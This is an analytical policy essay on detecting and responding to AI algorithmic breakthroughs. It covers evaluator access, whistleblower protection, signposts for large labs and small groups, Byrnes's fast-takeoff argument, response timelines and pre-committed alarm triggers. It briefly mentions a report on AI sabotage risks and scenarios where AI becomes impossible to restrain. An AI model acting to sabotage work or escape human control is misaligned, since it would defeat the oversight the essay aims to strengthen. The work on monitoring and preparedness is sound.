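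California's whistleblower protection is poorly suited to disclosures of algorithmic breakthroughs. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not include the researcher who invented the method. The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. A discovery that makes training ten times cheaper meets neither condition. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or outside evaluators.

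A dispute at OpenAI shows why outside evaluators matter here. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

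The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because that depends on what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's policies allowed. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling the disclosure of its secrets. But an evaluator that relies on interviews will learn less if employees think a frank answer could get them fired, and they would be most careful about secrets such as a breakthrough. Companies could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before an assessment starts, on what staff may tell the evaluator. A law could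 then protect anyone who stays within that agreement, including researchers who don't work on safety.

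## Who could see a breakthrough, and how early

A company's own researchers would know about a breakthrough first, even if the company told outside evaluators everything. Others would learn of it at different times, depending on how far the work had got and what each of them could see.

A recent discovery in cryptography suggests the order in which different groups usually learn of a breakthrough. According to a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), researchers there and at OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet "in recent months", while testing unreleased models, and promptly told the US government. The National Security Agency called for a faster move to newer encryption on December 2, and the companies confirmed their findings on December 5. The companies are keeping the exact discovery dates secret, so outsiders can't work out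 how long the government had known.

### A breakthrough at a large company

Suppose a team at a large company finds a method that makes pretraining ten times as efficient. It has the idea in week 0 and finishes a small experiment in week 4. Tests at several larger sizes end in week 16. The company finishes training a full model in week 30 and releases it in week 42. These dates are assumptions, though o1-preview came out about 42 weeks after the Q* leak.

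| Observer | Idea | Small experiment | Larger confirmation | Internal model | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | A proposal | Gain at small scale | Gain at several sizes | Full results | Full results |
| Company leadership | Usually nothing | A summary, at most | Efficiency gain and a request for chips | Full results | Full results |
| Evaluator with access | Nothing | Nothing, unless staff mention it | Efficiency figures and interviews | Loss and test scores | The finished model |
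| Regulator | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | A notice, if the run is large enough | Required reports |
| Rival researchers | Perhaps the same idea | Nothing | Rumours | Leaks | The model's answers |
| Public | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Leaks | Scores and price |

A breakthrough is almost impossible to detect in the first four weeks. Most research ideas fail, so a manager who read every proposal couldn't pick out the breakthrough. Even the team may underestimate the method if its advantage grows with scale.

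People outside the team could first have strong evidence when the team tries to confirm its finding at a larger scale. The team then needs many more chips, and managers who have to take them from other projects will want to see the results. An evaluator could see the same results, but only if its agreement with the company covers unfinished research.

Evaluators have so far had less continuous access than that. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw some of the evidence that the public got only in summary, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. On May 8, more than two months after the report came out, METR published its view that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

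The regulator may get its first notice while the full model is training, but the notice needn't mention the method. If the company uses the efficiency gain to shrink the training run, the regulator may get no notice at all.

Rivals may discover a breakthrough themselves, without a leak. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that scale-dependent methods get easier to discover as everyone's compute grows. Even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. Companies with similar chips could therefore find the same method at about the same time, much as Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses in encryption. That would give outsiders a second chance to hear about it.

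### A small group that no threshold covers

Suppose a university group or a start-up with eight H100 chips makes the discovery. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take about a year to perform 10^23 FLOP, the EU's rough test for a general-purpose model. They would take about a century to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Hardware like this has been enough for many past discoveries. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would still have been possible with only eight H100s, or with only the total compute used to train GPT-2. But among the improvements that took significant resources to develop, the amount needed doubled every year.

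| Observer | Idea | Small experiment | Larger confirmation | Internal model | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | A proposal | Gain on simple tasks | Gain at a few sizes | Full results | Full results |
| Head of the group | The proposal | The same as the team | The same as the team | Full results | Full results |
| Outside evaluator | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless invited | Nothing, unless invited | The finished model |
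| Regulator | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Whatever the public sees |
| Rival researchers | Perhaps a talk | Paper and code, if published | Paper and code, if published | Rumours | The model's answers |
| Public | Nothing | A paper few people read | A paper few people read | Nothing | A demonstration |

Most of the signposts fail when a breakthrough comes from a small group with an unfashionable idea. There is no large training run to count, no record of past losses to compare with, and no legal duty to report. Leaks are less likely because fewer people know. Career moves are also less informative. Barnett notes that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government that secretly recruited them might be noticed. The small group may not include any of these researchers.

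A small group's breakthrough could still show up in published papers and code, or in cheap tests of learning from little data, provided that the group publishes its work or enters the tests. Either can give months of warning, because a small group has to find more chips before it can build anything large. An observer might also notice that the group had raised money or rented a few hundred chips, though many start-ups do that.

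A small group could also reach a dangerous capability by following a large company. This gives more warning, because the large company's model is itself a signpost that everyone can see once it is released. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a guess that the compute needed to match an existing model will fall 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. If that rate continued, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would come within reach of the eight chips, running for a year, after about 2.3 years, or between 1.3 and 10 years across the interval.

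### Byrnes's argument for almost no warning

The small-group case would be most dangerous if a new method led quickly to AI far beyond human ability. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects something like this, probably in 5 to 25 years. His argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligence will come from a different kind of learning algorithm, not from language models.
2. The new algorithm will need very little compute.
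3. Few people will be needed to get from the first striking results to superintelligence.
4. That step will take two years at most, and perhaps no time at all.

Ryan Greenblatt and others replied to him in the comments, and the exchange covers most of the disagreement.

Byrnes's main evidence that a different, better algorithm exists is the human brain. A fairly small genome describes it, and people with essentially the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. He thinks language models get most of their power by imitating human text, and so will never do something like founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He explains that nobody has found the better algorithm yet because simple ideas can take a long time to find, as with wheels on suitcases and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still missing when he wrote.

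One commenter doubts that the brain is so different. Several alternatives to the transformer match it without doing much better, which suggests they all share a bottleneck and most gains come from scale. But they may share it because they are all trained in much the same way, so their similar performance doesn't rule out a very different algorithm.

In 2026 language models helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and found new weaknesses in cryptography. This counts against another part of Byrnes's premise, that they would remain research aids comparable to programming tools. Language models could still stall before superintelligence, but that looks less likely than it did in 2025. They might also find the new algorithm themselves, in which case a large company would probably have it first.

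Byrnes guesses that a single gaming chip could train an AI with human-level abilities from scratch. He puts the training compute at less than a thousandth of GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Ten H100s could do that in about eight weeks, and the run would be a fifth of the EU's lowest compute threshold.

Greenblatt replied that the first version to work would be inefficient, so someone with a large cluster would have a system that could automate much of AI research more than a year before a gaming chip was enough. The history of language models supports this. Using figures from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Forethought calculates that training became about 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 at the scales developers used, but only 155 times as efficient at a fixed 10^18 FLOP.

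Byrnes thinks past curves of this kind are weak evidence about a very different algorithm. That is reasonable, but he then has to rely on estimates of how much computation the brain does, which vary widely. Another commenter estimates the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take ten H100s more than two years.

Few people could see a breakthrough early. Byrnes estimates that going from the first striking results to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research. In AI 2027, a well-known scenario based on language models, the same step takes millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks most of the work comes before the first striking results, because an algorithm that learns without imitating people has to be nearly complete before it can do anything impressive.

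Greenblatt objected that the core of a language model is simple too, since a 30-page guide could explain it, yet today's models took many years of engineering. Another commenter argued that evolution improves brains in small steps, each of which has to be useful. The brain may therefore combine something like 20 separate ideas, and researchers might have a working but mediocre AI long before they found them all. The reply was that someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though its inventors improved it gradually.

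In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) estimates that, apart from the transformer and the correct choice of training settings, improvements to the core learning algorithm have made language-model training less than ten times more efficient since 2018. One of his examples is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 for $73 instead of about $43,000. He suggests this 600-fold saving could come from cheaper hardware (6×), better learning algorithms (5×), software tuned to the chips (2.5×) and better data (8×).

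Byrnes concludes that researchers quickly use up most of what a new idea offers, so there would be no long series of improvements to slow things down. He admits that he has never trained a language model and that the analogy is weak evidence. The same history also supports Greenblatt, because the transformer needed huge amounts of compute to become as valuable as it did.

**A short interval.** Byrnes compares the new algorithm to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to skilled human level took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took little more. Greenblatt replied that programs took many years to pass through the human range in both games, and estimated that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new algorithm with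 imitation of human data, producing useful but weaker systems earlier. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way, because people learn by asking about what they don't understand rather than repeating it.

The record of gradual improvement favours Greenblatt. Even reasoning models, the largest change since the transformer, produced a steeper trend rather than an immediate leap to superintelligence. But almost all of this record comes from language models, and Byrnes is not talking about them.

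Greenblatt's extra compute might not alert a regulator. If a group reached the level of a skilled human with ten H100s in 12 weeks, 300 times as much compute would mean running 3,000 chips for another 12 weeks. That would cost about $12 million at $2 per chip-hour and use 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Byrnes's full scenario requires all four premises, and the claim about compute looks the weakest. Most of the signposts would still miss a milder version, since a new algorithm that took five years to become dangerous could spend most of that time below every threshold. Byrnes also expects the algorithm's developers to keep improving it instead of releasing it, because they wouldn't need early revenue to fund a cheap system. If so, the events in the table's last column might never happen.

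### Lead time and response time

A warning is useful only if there is time to act on it. The steps below use recent examples where possible:

- **Confirming the signal: 4 weeks.** METR (2026) took about this long to review Anthropic's February 11 report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6, with an unredacted copy.
- **Convening officials: 2 weeks.** This is an assumption.
- **Running evaluations: 11 weeks.** METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took this long.
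- **Changing a rule: 18 weeks.** Six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety on September 29, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. The accord had no dates at first. As reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have now agreed to hire auditors by December 31 and have minimum internal standards for safety controls by January 31, 2027.

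Eighteen weeks is optimistic for a binding rule, because the accord is voluntary. It also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

Together, the four steps take 35 weeks. If a government had already chosen evaluators, arranged their access and written a rule that applied once they confirmed the signal, it might need only 8 weeks: 2 to confirm, 1 to convene, 4 to evaluate and 1 to apply the rule.

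The table applies both response times to the large company's breakthrough. In that case, the company finishes a model in week 30 and releases it in week 42.

| First usable signal | Arrives in week | Evaluations finished | New rule in force | Prepared response finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator sees the larger tests | 16 | 33 | 51 | 24 |
| Regulator reads a quarterly report | 29 at the latest | 46 | 64 | 37 |
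| Public sees the release | 42 | 59 | 77 | 50 |

Only the first two observers' signals lead to a new rule before release, and only with preparation. Preparation saves 27 weeks, while giving the signal to an evaluator instead of waiting for the quarterly report saves 13. However, the evaluators who finish in week 23 would be testing medium-sized or half-trained models, so they could judge the efficiency gain well but could only estimate what the final model might do.

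The same comparison gives worse results for Byrnes's scenario. If the interval between the first striking result and superintelligence is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 104 weeks, a 35-week response that started immediately would finish in time in 66% of cases, and an 8-week response in 92%. If officials took 26 weeks to notice an obscure group, those figures would fall to 41% and 67%. Even a response that finished in time might not work, because Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people or organisations to be able to train such a system once the method is known.

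Some remedies also take much longer to carry out than to decide on. Anthropic and OpenAI already know which encryption is weak and have a replacement, but they don't expect to finish moving their own systems to it until the first half of 2027.

Barnett therefore argues that governments should act before a clear alarm. Nobody knows which capability, or how many untracked chips, would make AI impossible to restrain, so governments might recognise the point of no return only after passing it. Barnett recommends mandatory reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Further options include audits, interviews with researchers, and inspectors based permanently at AI companies, as they are at American nuclear plants. These measures would also help with false alarms, since an inspector already on site can check a rumour in days.

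### Using cheap signposts to decide where to look

No single signpost covers both large companies and small groups. An observer can watch many signposts that take little effort to check, and investigate closely only the claims that pass those checks.

Take the earlier illustration of 200 striking claims a year, one of them real. Suppose an analyst's first reading keeps 98% of real breakthroughs and 20% of other claims, and each later check keeps 90% of real ones and 10% of the rest. If the checks make independent mistakes, the numbers are:

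| Check | Claims checked | Work per claim | Total work | Share of passing claims that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the paper, post or report | 200 | 1 hour | 5 person-weeks | 2% |
| Run the code or ask the developer for data | 41 | 1 person-week | 41 person-weeks | 18% |
| Full study by an evaluator | 5 | 28 person-weeks | 136 person-weeks | 67% |

About four people could do all of this in a year, while giving every claim a full study would take more than 100. But the three checks together miss about a fifth of real breakthroughs, so the observer should occasionally study a rejected claim to see how often the early checks are wrong.

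The second check should depend on what raised the alarm. For example, a sudden fall in the loss of a company's models should be checked by plotting loss against training compute, and a small group's paper by testing its method at larger sizes.

The first reading also has to cover unfashionable research. Byrnes expects work on the dangerous algorithm to look like a minor field, with a few enthusiasts and some niche uses, until shortly before the algorithm matters. An analyst who follows only language-model benchmarks would miss it.

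### What to commit to in advance

Almost every alarm described so far had a plausible innocent explanation, and some of those explanations were right. An observer who waits for an alarm before deciding which explanations to accept can always find one. It is better to decide some of this beforehand and publish the decisions with a date.

The trigger should be exact, so a commitment has to name the test, the version, the settings and the maximum cost. "90% on ARC-AGI-3" was ambiguous because the result depended on the test software. For a small group, the trigger might be a model trained from scratch with less than 10^22 FLOP that beats the best language models on two unrelated tests chosen now.

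The observer should also list the innocent explanations and the evidence needed for each. Leaked test questions, for example, should cancel an alarm only if the score drops on new questions. If nobody has produced the evidence by a set date, such as four weeks later, the alarm stands and the next check begins. The same should happen if the developer refuses to share data, because otherwise the easiest way to end an investigation would be to withhold it.

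Each level of alarm needs a named person to act on it and a limit on what that person may do. A first alarm might permit only a request for data, and a confirmed one might permit delaying a release by a few weeks. Small, reversible steps make it easier to act on weak evidence. The commitment should also specify what would end the alarm, so that a temporary measure doesn't become permanent because nobody wants to be responsible for lifting it.

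Officials should also agree on what to tell the public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the encryption warnings came out. Rumours about an AI solution to a famous mathematical problem were already spreading when Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards on Monday, November 30. On Wednesday the National Security Agency called for immediate upgrades, while a separate government statement said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. The companies and the government did not coordinate their statements until Saturday. A short notice drafted beforehand, with blanks for what is affected, how soon and what people should do, could have gone out on Wednesday.
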